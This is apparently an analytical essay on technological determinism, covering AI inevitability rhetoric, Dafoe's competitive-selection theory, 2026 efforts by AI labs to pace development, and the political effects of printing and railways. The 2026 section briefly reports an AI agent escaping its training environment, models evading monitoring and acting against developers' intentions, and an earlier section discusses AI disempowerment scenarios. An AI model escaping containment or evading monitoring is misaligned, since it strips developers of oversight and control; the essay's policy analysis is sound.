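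Leach notices that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and also warned that heavy regulation would stall it. These claims conflict unless the witnesses meant that AI will arrive somewhere in the world regardless, but that American leadership in it is fragile. They did talk a great deal about American leadership. The study shows that senators and executives shared a way of talking, but not that the senators got it from the executives or would have written different laws without it.

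The executives also differ in how they talk about technology. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) labelled sentences in fourteen texts by seven AI executives and investors according to their attitude to technology, then scored each text by subtracting its weighted critical labels from its weighted enthusiastic ones. The scores ranged from one-sidedly enthusiastic, for Marc Andreessen, to strongly critical, for a 2023 text by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ten of the fourteen texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the driver of progress. The label for the second idea covers sentences that call technology the "essential, primary, or inevitable" driver, so a text could receive it without claiming that technology's course is inevitable. Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about the texts' effect on readers.

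Governments use similar language. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but attached different political and economic plans to it. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such stories can lock countries into these plans, because people expect returns on investments and expect promises to be kept. This lock-in resembles Hughes's momentum, but it can begin before the technology works.

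Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos by Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. They found determinism in all three, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. But a warning about what will happen if nobody acts is a conditional forecast, not determinism. MIRI wants governments to build an off switch for AI development, which suggests it thinks people can stop. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

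None of these studies tests whether the claim of inevitability is true. A company that sells AI benefits if legislators believe that nobody can stop it, which is a good reason to ask the company for evidence but doesn't show that the company is wrong. Dafoe answers the constructivists by arguing that rivalry can force a choice on people even when most of them would prefer another one. Studying speeches cannot refute that argument.

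### What the takeover scenarios leave out

Jedlička criticises the lack of resistance in two scenarios, Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both leave out mechanisms that have redirected earlier technologies. People decide what a technology means for them, and then organise for or against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ in labour law, welfare and censorship, so AI may spread through them at different speeds and with different results. Within the home, some people may grow attached to AI companions while others rebel against being managed by a machine.

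Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", a point at which the response to AI's expected arrival becomes strong enough to change how AI develops. This point might come before any great technical breakthrough and even prevent one.

Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and says that his framework is not a complete predictive model and does not rule out disempowerment. He also allows that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. The machine-breakers of 1811 did not stop the power loom. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The precedents can't settle whether that assumption is right, because in every one the authorities still needed human soldiers and police who were willing to obey.

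## Does competition force societies to adopt the same technologies?

Suppose the resistance Jedlička describes succeeds in one country, and unions and voters keep AI out of most offices and factories, while a neighboring country adopts it everywhere. Allan Dafoe's theory is about what then happens to the first country.

### From one adopter to everyone

Dafoe began with long-run patterns that nobody seems to have chosen, which studies of a single invention tend to miss. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gives the example of farming, citing evidence that its spread probably left the median person less healthy for a very long time. This would be hard to explain if history were only the sum of what people were trying to achieve.

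Dafoe's explanation, called military–economic adaptationism, is the best-known form of competitive selection. It holds that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt technologies they were at first free to ignore. When one group uses a new technology to become richer or better armed, it can undersell its neighbours or take their land. The neighbours either copy that group or lose resources to it, and eventually most of the surviving groups use the technology. Farming fits this well, since farmland can feed many more people than the same area of forest, and a large number of badly fed farmers can push out a small number of healthy foragers.

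This leaves room for the constructivist view. Dafoe describes selection as working in layers, with psychology and local culture at the bottom, military and economic rivalry above them, and the natural environment at the top. People can choose freely in the lower layers until their choice puts them at a greater disadvantage than the layer above allows. Wars are rare in any one place and decade, so a historian who studies a single factory will find many choices but will seldom see war limit them.

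Most groups change before a rival defeats them. A government can imagine losing a war and reform beforehand, just as aircraft designers can find a badly shaped wing in a wind tunnel without crashing a plane. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It makes the theory more realistic but much harder to test. If a minister buys drones, citing a rival who never attacks, the minister may have foreseen a real danger or may just have wanted drones. Dafoe concedes that a critic could attribute such a purchase to an ideology of military greatness.

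The theory is testable only if it predicts something that an explanation based on ideology doesn't, such as faster adoption when threats from abroad increase. *Technological Change and the International System* provides evidence of this kind by linking rivalry to adoption. The paper also explains that adoption needs outside pressure because existing businesses threatened by new technologies lobby governments to block them. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Leaders tend to give in to the lobbies when the world is calm and override them when threats from abroad grow. Stalin told the Soviet Union in 1931 that it was 50 or 100 years behind and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. But the paper tries to explain worldwide waves of adoption, not why one country moves faster than another.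 It supports the claim that rivalry speeds up adoption, which is much weaker than the claim that no country could have refused.

### How long can a country hold out?

How long a country can refuse a technology depends on how much the technology benefits its rivals. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at a yearly rate *g* while the other grows at a lower rate *h*, then after *t* years the first is ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))^*t* times as large as the second. It is twice as large after ln 2 / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*)) years.

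If two economies start at the same size and one grows 4% a year while the other grows 2%, the faster one becomes twice as large as the other in 35 to 36 years. If it grows 30% a year instead, this takes less than three years. If the slower country's government spends ten years debating whether to copy its neighbour, the neighbour's economy will be about 21% larger than its own in the first case and about eleven times as large in the second. The government will probably have lost some influence in the first case, and in the second it may no longer be able to decide anything.

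No one knows whether AI will make any economy grow by 30% a year, and a larger economy doesn't guarantee a stronger army. A country that falls behind can also grow quickly once it starts copying, provided the leading country will sell it what it needs. Still, two people who agree with Dafoe's theory may disagree about whether it matters for AI because they expect different growth rates. Someone who expects 4% a year rather than 30% would think a country has a generation to experiment with its own arrangements.

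### Japan and the black ships

Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose rulers turned away from guns for two centuries, a choice that military rivalry would normally have ruled out. Japanese armies had used firearms heavily in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, in power from 1603, ruled a society with the samurai at the top and wanted little contact with the outside world. In Dafoe's account, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the country had "lost the technology".

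That last claim is too strong. Lords in Tokugawa Japan kept matchlock guns in their armouries, and farmers used them against wild animals. Japan mostly stopped improving its guns, while Europeans went on fighting one another and improving theirs. Dafoe's argument still holds, because it requires only that Japan's guns fell behind Europe's.

In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated their cannon, and demanded that the country open itself to trade. He said he would return for an answer with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when reformers took power in the emperor's name. They sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia in a war.

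It is hard to argue that the Japanese of the 1850s modernised because their own values had changed. Dafoe chose this case because it is unusually clear. Elsewhere, countries often imitate neighbours they admire, which are usually rich and powerful, so it is difficult to tell whether they are acting out of admiration or fear. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island. A state on the Asian steppe could not have done so.

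The case can also be read the other way, since two hundred years is about eight generations, and the choice was real for the people who lived in them. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, argues that such cases should make us think the viable paths are broader and more numerous than we would naively assume. I find that persuasive about the premodern world, but less reassuring about a world in which a technologically stronger rival arrives after three years instead of two hundred.

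### Strength and who rules

Even if rivalry forces a country to adopt a technology, it may not determine who governs. Competition favors stronger countries, so it constrains the distribution of power within a country only if some distributions make the country stronger than others would with the same technology. If an elected government and a dictatorship would get equal strength from the same steamships, rivalry may force the country to adopt steamships, but its institutions will determine who holds power.

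In Meiji Japan, military competition helped end the samurai's hold on power but left several forms of government possible. The new government abolished the samurai's hereditary privileges and began conscripting commoners in 1873, because a mass army with rifles was stronger than a small class of hereditary warriors. A small circle of oligarchs replaced the samurai, but the powers whose armed forces Japan was copying had quite different governments. France was a republic from 1870, Britain was a parliamentary monarchy, and in Germany the chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to parliament.

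Selection between forms of government can also be very slow. If democracies grew at 2.5% a year and autocracies at 2%, an average democracy would take about 142 years to become twice as large as an autocracy that started at the same size. Both forms could coexist for a long time even if one was better at producing wealth. To conclude from Dafoe's theory that AI will decide who rules, one would have to show that AI gives one form of government a large advantage, and that governments of that form can exploit it before their rivals adapt.

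Rivalry can also shift power inside a country when leaders invoke it. Dafoe observes that the claim that a country is losing ground to an adversary is very persuasive in domestic politics almost everywhere. A president who makes that claim may get a larger budget, more secrecy and fewer questions from the legislature, whether or not the danger is real or the country ends up stronger. If leaders in many countries do this at once, power will become more concentrated in all of them without any selection among countries.

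### Shelter and restraint

Some governments face little competitive pressure. Wiblin asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really plans its cities with invasion in mind. Dafoe replied that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era but has not disappeared. North Korea's economy is a small fraction of South Korea's, yet the same family has governed it since 1948. Its rulers adopted nuclear weapons, the technology they most needed to deter an attack, and could then neglect many others.

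A country that wins the competition is also protected from it. If AI gave one state such a large lead that no rival could threaten it, outside pressure would no longer limit what its rulers did at home. They would have more choice than any government has today, while everyone else would have lost theirs.

States without this kind of shelter have also held back from weapons, most easily when the weapons were of little use to them. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack in 1969, three years before an international convention banned them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States did not restart its own, and had little need to because it had nuclear weapons. This suggests that states can show restraint, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so with AI, which governments and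 companies want for almost everything.

### The attempt to slow down in 2026

AI companies have recently provided something close to a real-world test of Dafoe's theory. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. According to the text quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they believed that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

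Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do. A company in that position would race even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, so an agreement would need penalties. The letter fits the assurance game at least as well. In that game, each player would rather go slowly as long as the others do too, so the main thing missing is reliable evidence about what the others are doing, which is easier to supply than a means of enforcing penalties.

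Two companies did slow down unilaterally. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and said that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic then postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). The company's head, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

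The public may have gained less time than Anthropic gave up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research was continuing in the meantime. Anthropic is also trying out a mandatory 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If this rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The model's estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait repeated with every new system gains more time than one long postponement.

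These cases show that a company can slow down alone, though perhaps only for about as long as its lead lasts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues that competition can also spread caution, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition still selects among practices here, but it favors those that skilled people approve of. This depends on companies needing those people, and they may need them less as AI does more of the research. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation to govern the pace of AI development.

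### What would the companies agree to limit?

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, so they want to restrain the race without ending it. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement without these details might work if the race is an assurance game, in which each company would hold back if it expected the others to, but it would not work if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would gain by breaking the agreement whatever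 the others did.

They suggested perplexity as the measure, following OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* words that came next, its loss is *L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's results while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

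Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it reflects only pre-training and misses what models learn in post-training from the rewards and penalties of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

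Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), using the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. They consider the proposal good, but weaker than other ways of slowing down.

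Even honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships, navies built large cruisers instead. Kaplan expects the shift to reinforcement learning to increase the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, and says that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

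Better measures would still not cover developers that had not signed. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the American companies could wait together for roughly that long before Chinese developers caught up. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, and therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

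## What did printing do to the authority of church and state?

Johann Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and presses went from rare to common between 1460 and 1480, as Duffy (2000) recounts in *The Unacknowledged Revolution*. Nobody negotiated over the pace. A century after Gutenberg, much of northern Europe had left the Catholic Church, and printing probably has a stronger reputation than any other technology for bringing down an authority. It is also a fairer test of determinism than most inventions, because China and Korea had it long before Gutenberg, while the Ottoman Empire made little use of it in its main language until the nineteenth century.

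### Eisenstein's revolution

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued for print's importance at greatest length in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), though her earlier article *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968) already contained much of the argument. A hard-working copyist finished two books in a little under a year, while an early printed edition was between 200 and 1,000 copies. An edition of 1,000 would have taken 500 copyists roughly a year.

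Monks and friars had copied texts for centuries, and some abbeys collected village tithes to pay for it. When printers, who were mostly laymen running a business, took over this work, the religious orders lost one of their plainly useful jobs, and critics found it easier to call them parasites. Like Martin Luther, earlier dissenters such as John Wycliffe and Jan Hus had wanted ordinary people to read the Bible in their own language, but they had only scribes to supply it. Luther had printers, and his thirty publications probably sold well over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, according to an estimate quoted in Eisenstein's chapter *Western Christendom Disrupted* (2013).

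The Church did not expect printing to weaken its authority. Its officials had welcomed printing as a gift from God that would help in the crusade against the Turks, and it was one of the printers' biggest early customers. The first dated European printed works are indulgences, certificates that promised the buyer relief from punishment for sins. In 1517 Luther protested against the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his protest after having helped to create the grievance.

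### Did print make texts reliable?

Eisenstein also credited print with "fixity", meaning that it gave scattered readers the same text and preserved it. Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), replied that printing alone doesn't guarantee this. Printers in early modern England pirated books, altered them and put the wrong names on them, so readers had no reason to trust a page just because it was printed. Johns argued that people made print reliable through printers' reputations, guild rules and licences, much as Pinch and Bijker argued that social groups settled what a bicycle was. Johns describes how writers could join together to license their own books and mark them as trustworthy, in a passage reproduced in kfitz's *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*.

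Eisenstein and Johns debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, and Williams (2004) summarises the exchange in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*. Eisenstein thought they agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but complained that Johns conflated fifteenth-century print shops with the industrial presses of four hundred years later. Johns agreed that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history, and said he meant to supplement Eisenstein's book rather than replace it. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass has since argued that, despite the problems with Eisenstein's thesis, the effects of printing were even more revolutionary than she proposed.

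I think Johns is right about fixity, but that his point matters more for the history of science than for the history of authority. Luther complained about printers who garbled the Gospel in hasty reprints for a quick profit, and his movement spread anyway. A pamphlet full of mistakes can still persuade a town to get rid of its bishop. This requires enough copies and a willing printer, and the guilds and licensers Johns describes had a good deal of influence over both.

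### Did cities with presses turn Protestant?

Rich, literate and independent cities might have attracted both printers and Protestant preachers, in which case the press need not have caused cities to become Protestant. The economist Jared Rubin tried to separate the two explanations in *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014), using data on which European cities had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

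The proposed mechanism is that people who lived near a press could get Protestant pamphlets more cheaply. The pamphlets were usually about eight pages long, cheap, easy to hide and written to be read aloud to people who could not read. Because transport was expensive and there was no copyright, they spread mainly when printers in other cities reprinted them.

To deal with the problem of hidden causes, Rubin used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a city more likely to have a press but has no other influence on its religion. The instrument was distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners kept the alloy for casting type secret, so the craft spread outward from there. The calculation has two steps:

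- Press = *a* + *b* × (distance from Mainz) + *c* × (other traits of the city)
- Probability of being Protestant = Φ(*d* + *e* × (press predicted by the first step) + *f* × (other traits))

Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other traits include population, the presence of a bishop or university, and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and Huldrych Zwingli preached. The working-paper version, Rubin (2011), gives these estimates of how much more likely a city with an early press was to be Protestant:

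| Year | Adjusting for other traits only | Also using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear difference | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 percentage points | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 11.0 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points |

The published article puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more.

These effects are enormous, and they depend heavily on the instrument, distance from Mainz. Without any adjustment, cities with presses were less likely to be Protestant. Rubin attributes this mainly to size, because larger cities were more likely to have a press but, among cities of the same political status, less likely to turn Protestant. Adjusting for size and other traits removes the negative link, and using distance from Mainz then raises the estimates much further. Rubin thinks the most obvious reason for this further rise is that the Church was one of the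 largest early users of print, so presses were common where it was strong, which hid part of their effect. That is plausible, but the estimates would also rise if distance from Mainz influenced religion in some way besides printing. Mainz lies on the Rhine, one of Europe's main trade routes, and cities near it may have shared habits or contacts that nobody recorded. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop or was self-governing, among other things, but such checks cannot cover traits that are missing from the data. With a different statistical model, the estimate for 1600 is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. I trust that there was an early effect of some size more than I trust any of the exact figures.

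The Reformation also affected printing. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that it played a decisive part in promoting printing in everyday languages in the Holy Roman Empire, the German and neighbouring territories where it began. This can't explain Rubin's result, because the presses in the data were in place at least 17 years before Luther's protest. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, by Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, reaches a similar conclusion about the press with a different method. It uses the fact that towns which built public mechanical clocks early also tended to get presses early, probably because both needed skilled craftsmen. Rubin worked on both papers, so this support is not fully independent.

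Factors other than printing also influenced which places became Protestant. *Adopting a new religion* finds that German territories farther from Wittenberg were less likely to convert. Cologne stayed Catholic even though it was among the leading German printing cities for decades.

Printing may also have made cities richer. About 200 of more than 1,000 European cities had a press by 1500, according to Dittmar's column *Information technology and economic change*. Dittmar's 2011 article of the same name, which also used distance from Mainz, found that those cities grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar ones. If presses made cities grow and were more common near Mainz, cities near Mainz should have grown faster, but Rubin found no such pattern in the regions where religion varied. Growth is also weak evidence about authority, because a city can grow quickly without a change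 in who rules it.

The Reformation greatly changed who held political power, mostly by moving it from Rome to city councils, princes and kings rather than to ordinary readers. In Strasbourg and Ulm, the councils brought in the new preachers. Towns that accepted the Reformation usually abolished the clergy's privileges and confiscated or destroyed Church property. Many princes welcomed reform because it strengthened them against the Church, and in England Henry VIII put himself at the head of it.

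### Printing in China and Korea

Chinese craftsmen were printing from carved wooden blocks centuries before Gutenberg, and made movable type in the 1040s. Korea had movable metal type about two hundred years before he did, and its own alphabet by 1445. Evon (2009) reports that metal type was so expensive that the Korean government effectively monopolised it, while everyone else relied mainly on woodblocks and handwriting. Evon adds that officials printed in the new alphabet mostly to teach Confucian morals, alongside texts in classical Chinese.

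Hippe (2015) adds that the Korean government printed the Confucian works that candidates needed for the civil service examinations. An official's career depended on mastering these works, so cheaper copies brought more people into the system rather than turning them against it. Confucians also disapproved of selling books for profit. Korean type-founders had only one employer, the government, so unlike European printers, they could not look for another customer if they offended it.

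Elverskog (2016) finds that Mongols printed on a huge scale for centuries, usually to earn Buddhist merit or to display the power of the state, and that most people could not read the results. He sees no sign that this printing transformed Mongolian society. Books that most people could not read were unlikely to spread dissent, even if they were cheap.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that printing undermines rulers wherever it goes. But the cases differ in printing technology as well as institutions, which complicates the comparison. A Korean printer needed more than 2,000 pieces of type even to print in the alphabet, because its letters combine into syllable blocks. A European needed far fewer, so part of the difference in cost came from the script. Chinese woodblocks were cheap enough for private publishers, who sold novels and study guides in great numbers without bringing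 down the examination system. Eisenstein (1980) allowed that in another setting people might have used the same technology for other ends, as in Asia, or refused it altogether.

### Did the sultans ban printing?

The Ottomans took up new weapons quickly but waited almost three centuries to authorise printing in Ottoman Turkish in Arabic script. In *The political economy of mass printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012) explain the delay in terms of legitimacy. People pay taxes more willingly to a ruler they think has a right to rule, and Ottoman religious authorities helped persuade them that the sultan did. Mass printing threatened the standing of these authorities, which depended partly on passing on knowledge by word of mouth. The sultan stood to lose more revenue from a weakened clergy than he could gain from a book trade.

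One argument is that European rulers had little reason to protect the Church from printers because it had become less useful to them more than a century before Gutenberg. The Ottomans authorised Arabic-script printing in the eighteenth century, once they had found other sources of legitimacy. This elegant explanation attributes the difference between Europe and the Ottoman Empire to their institutions rather than to the press.

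The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. Many histories report that a sultan outlawed printing in 1485, perhaps on pain of death. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to early modern Europeans. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians turned it into accepted fact. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz concludes that the surviving sources do not support the story, and that Europeans wanted to explain why the Ottomans seemed inadequate. One early European visitor, quoted in Pearse's *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), described a belief rather than a law, reporting that the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if someone printed them. Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul since around the end of the fifteenth century, so the technology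 itself was not illegal.

The slow growth of printing after the sultan permitted it is also evidence against a ban as the main obstacle. The decree of 1727 listed as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, yet printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the following century. If a ban had been holding back many eager printers, we would expect them to have started printing in the 1730s. Perhaps few readers wanted printed books while there were plenty of good scribes. A weaker form of the legitimacy theory, in which rulers did nothing to encourage printing, could still be true, but it is much harder to test.

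When printing did take hold, the state began printing before commercial presses did. Cairo was the first Ottoman city with a lasting urban print culture, and Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* dates its government printing to the 1820s and its commercial presses to the 1850s.

The long delay also fits Dafoe's theory of competition between states, because a sultan could go on winning wars for generations without printed books but would soon have lost one without cannon.

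### Licences, guilds and lists

European rulers could not keep the press out, so they tried to control who used it. In 1557, Mary I of England granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade. With few exceptions, only its members could print, which protected them from competitors. In return, the company's officers searched workshops and seized illegal books, at little cost to the Crown. A decree of 1586 confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge.

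The Catholic Church issued its first Index of Prohibited Books for all Catholics in 1559. Eisenstein notes that it added to the lists kept by local rulers. Being on the Index could be good publicity for a book, but taking advantage of this was riskier for a Catholic printer than for a Protestant one. The Church's ban on Bibles in everyday languages also closed off a large market. Printing grew faster in Protestant regions, though the Index was probably not the whole reason, since Venice, a great centre of Catholic printing, was losing trade in general.

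Protestants censored too. In 1543 England temporarily forbade women, apprentices and farm workers to read the Bible. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* describes how the scholar Sebastian Castellio upset the ministers of Calvinist Geneva, moved to Basel and published attacks on Calvin there. Genevan printers secretly produced books for Catholic France. An author or printer in trouble could often find a more tolerant government within a few days' travel.

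It was also hard to stop a city's printing by closing one shop. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities up to 1600. When an owner died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but newcomers entered and the city ended up with more competition. A censor also had to keep newcomers out, as a guild monopoly did.

Printing in England surged when the controls failed. Parliament abolished the court that enforced them in 1641, shortly before the civil war, and the London bookseller George Thomason collected more than 22,000 pamphlets, books and news-sheets in about twenty years. The presses had not improved. The change in the law explains only part of the increase, because the war also gave people more to argue about. Parliament disliked the surge too, and brought licensing back in 1643. When licensing lapsed in 1695, members of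 Parliament objected to the Stationers' monopoly at least as much as to censorship.

Rulers used printing too. Eisenstein points out that small printing jobs were as useful for official propaganda and paperwork as for sedition. A king could send the same proclamation to every town, and an official could fill in a printed form instead of writing out a document. Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell ordered a Bible for every parish church at the request of the printer, who stood to profit.

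### Whose costs fell?

Cheaper copying helps everyone who wants copies, but it can help rebels more than kings. Historians estimate that the price of books fell by about 85% after the press spread. Suppose a copy of a text used to cost 1 coin and now costs 0.15. A government with 10,000 coins could once buy 10,000 copies, and its opponents, with 1,000 coins, could buy 1,000. Now they can buy about 66,700 and 6,670. The government still has ten times as many. But if a movement needs 5,000 copies to spread beyond a few towns, the opponents can now afford enough for the first time, which the government could already do before the price fell.

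If the government punishes printing without permission, its opponents face an extra cost per copy, *r*, from bribes, smuggling and the risk of prison. With a budget of *b* and a price of *p* per copy, they can afford *b* / (*p* + *r*) copies. When *r* is 0.85 coins, they are back to 1,000 copies, while the government, which doesn't face the extra cost, still gets 66,700. With the penalty in place, the press increases the government's advantage from 10 to 1 to nearly 67 to 1.

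Printing lowered *p*, while *r* depended on institutions. In the divided Holy Roman Empire, *r* was often low because someone whom one prince considered a criminal could be welcomed by another as a taxpayer, and cheap printing helped the Church's opponents more than the Church. In Korea, where the state controlled the metal type and employed the people who studied the books, the savings went mainly to administration. In England, although presses worked the same way throughout, *r* fell within months in 1641 and then rose again.

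## Did railways centralise political power?

Among nineteenth-century technologies, railways were a likely candidate for putting a few people in charge of many. A railway needed hundreds of kilometres of land, a great deal of money, and staff who all kept to the same timetable, so nobody could move it and start again in the next town, as a printer could after upsetting a prince.

### Two predictions

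Karl Marx predicted in an 1853 newspaper article, *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, that railways would destroy the caste system. He thought British manufacturers wanted railways only to get Indian cotton out cheaply. But a country with railways needs workshops to repair the engines, and he expected these to lead to other industries. Factory work would then break up the hereditary division of labour on which caste rested.

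Caste survived the arrival of one of the world's largest railway networks in India, and it still strongly influences whom Indians marry and how parties look for votes. Organiser (2007), a Hindu nationalist magazine, claims that the railways strengthened caste. Caste's survival doesn't show that, but it is plausible. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas pointed out in the 1950s that trains, newspapers and the post allowed members of one caste in distant towns to meet and organise. Railways may have weakened caste rules about who sits next to whom while making caste more useful as a political group.

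Marx was less deterministic about who would benefit. In the same passage, reprinted in CPI(ML)'s *Karl Marx and Nineteenth Century India*, he wrote that the British would only lay down the "material premises" for a better life. Whether ordinary Indians gained would depend on who controlled the new industry, and he thought they would have to wait for a workers' government in Britain or the end of British rule.

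The historian Alfred Chandler made a narrower claim in *The Visible Hand* (1977), that railways were the first businesses that owners could not run in person. A collision between two passenger trains in October 1841 led the Western Railroad in Massachusetts to give each manager defined duties and a fixed place in a chain of command. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum, who ran the much longer Erie Railroad, explained that a superintendent could look after a fifty-mile line personally, but that a line of five hundred miles needed a system. Railways provided that system by employing salaried managers arranged in ranks.

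Chandler's claim has held up much better than Marx's, since large railways nearly everywhere ended up with such a hierarchy. But it is about how people run a railway, and we can infer little from it about who governs the country.

### American and Prussian railways

The United States and Prussia began building railways in the same decade, with much the same British technology and very different governments. In *Politics and Industrialization* (1994), the historian Colleen Dunlavy shows that in the 1830s and 1840s Prussia, an authoritarian monarchy with a strong bureaucracy, left its railways more to the market than the United States did.

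American state governments competed with one another for trade and spent heavily to get it. By 1838 they had borrowed $42.9 million for railways, according to Dunlavy's earlier article *Mirror Images* (1991). In 1840 an observer put total American railway investment at no more than about $106 million, so the states had probably supplied at least 40% of it. They also interfered a good deal with the railways. Pennsylvania taxed freight on its biggest railway, partly to protect the canals and railways it had built, and Maryland taxed passengers on the line to Washington because this raised money without annoying its own taxpayers.

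The Prussian crown limited its spending on railways because it feared having to share power. In 1820 it had promised not to take on new debt without the consent of a national assembly, which it did not want to call. Financing railways on the American scale would have required it to borrow, and therefore to call the assembly. So the crown left construction to private companies and gave them modest help, such as buying about $700,000 of shares in the line from Berlin to Anhalt.

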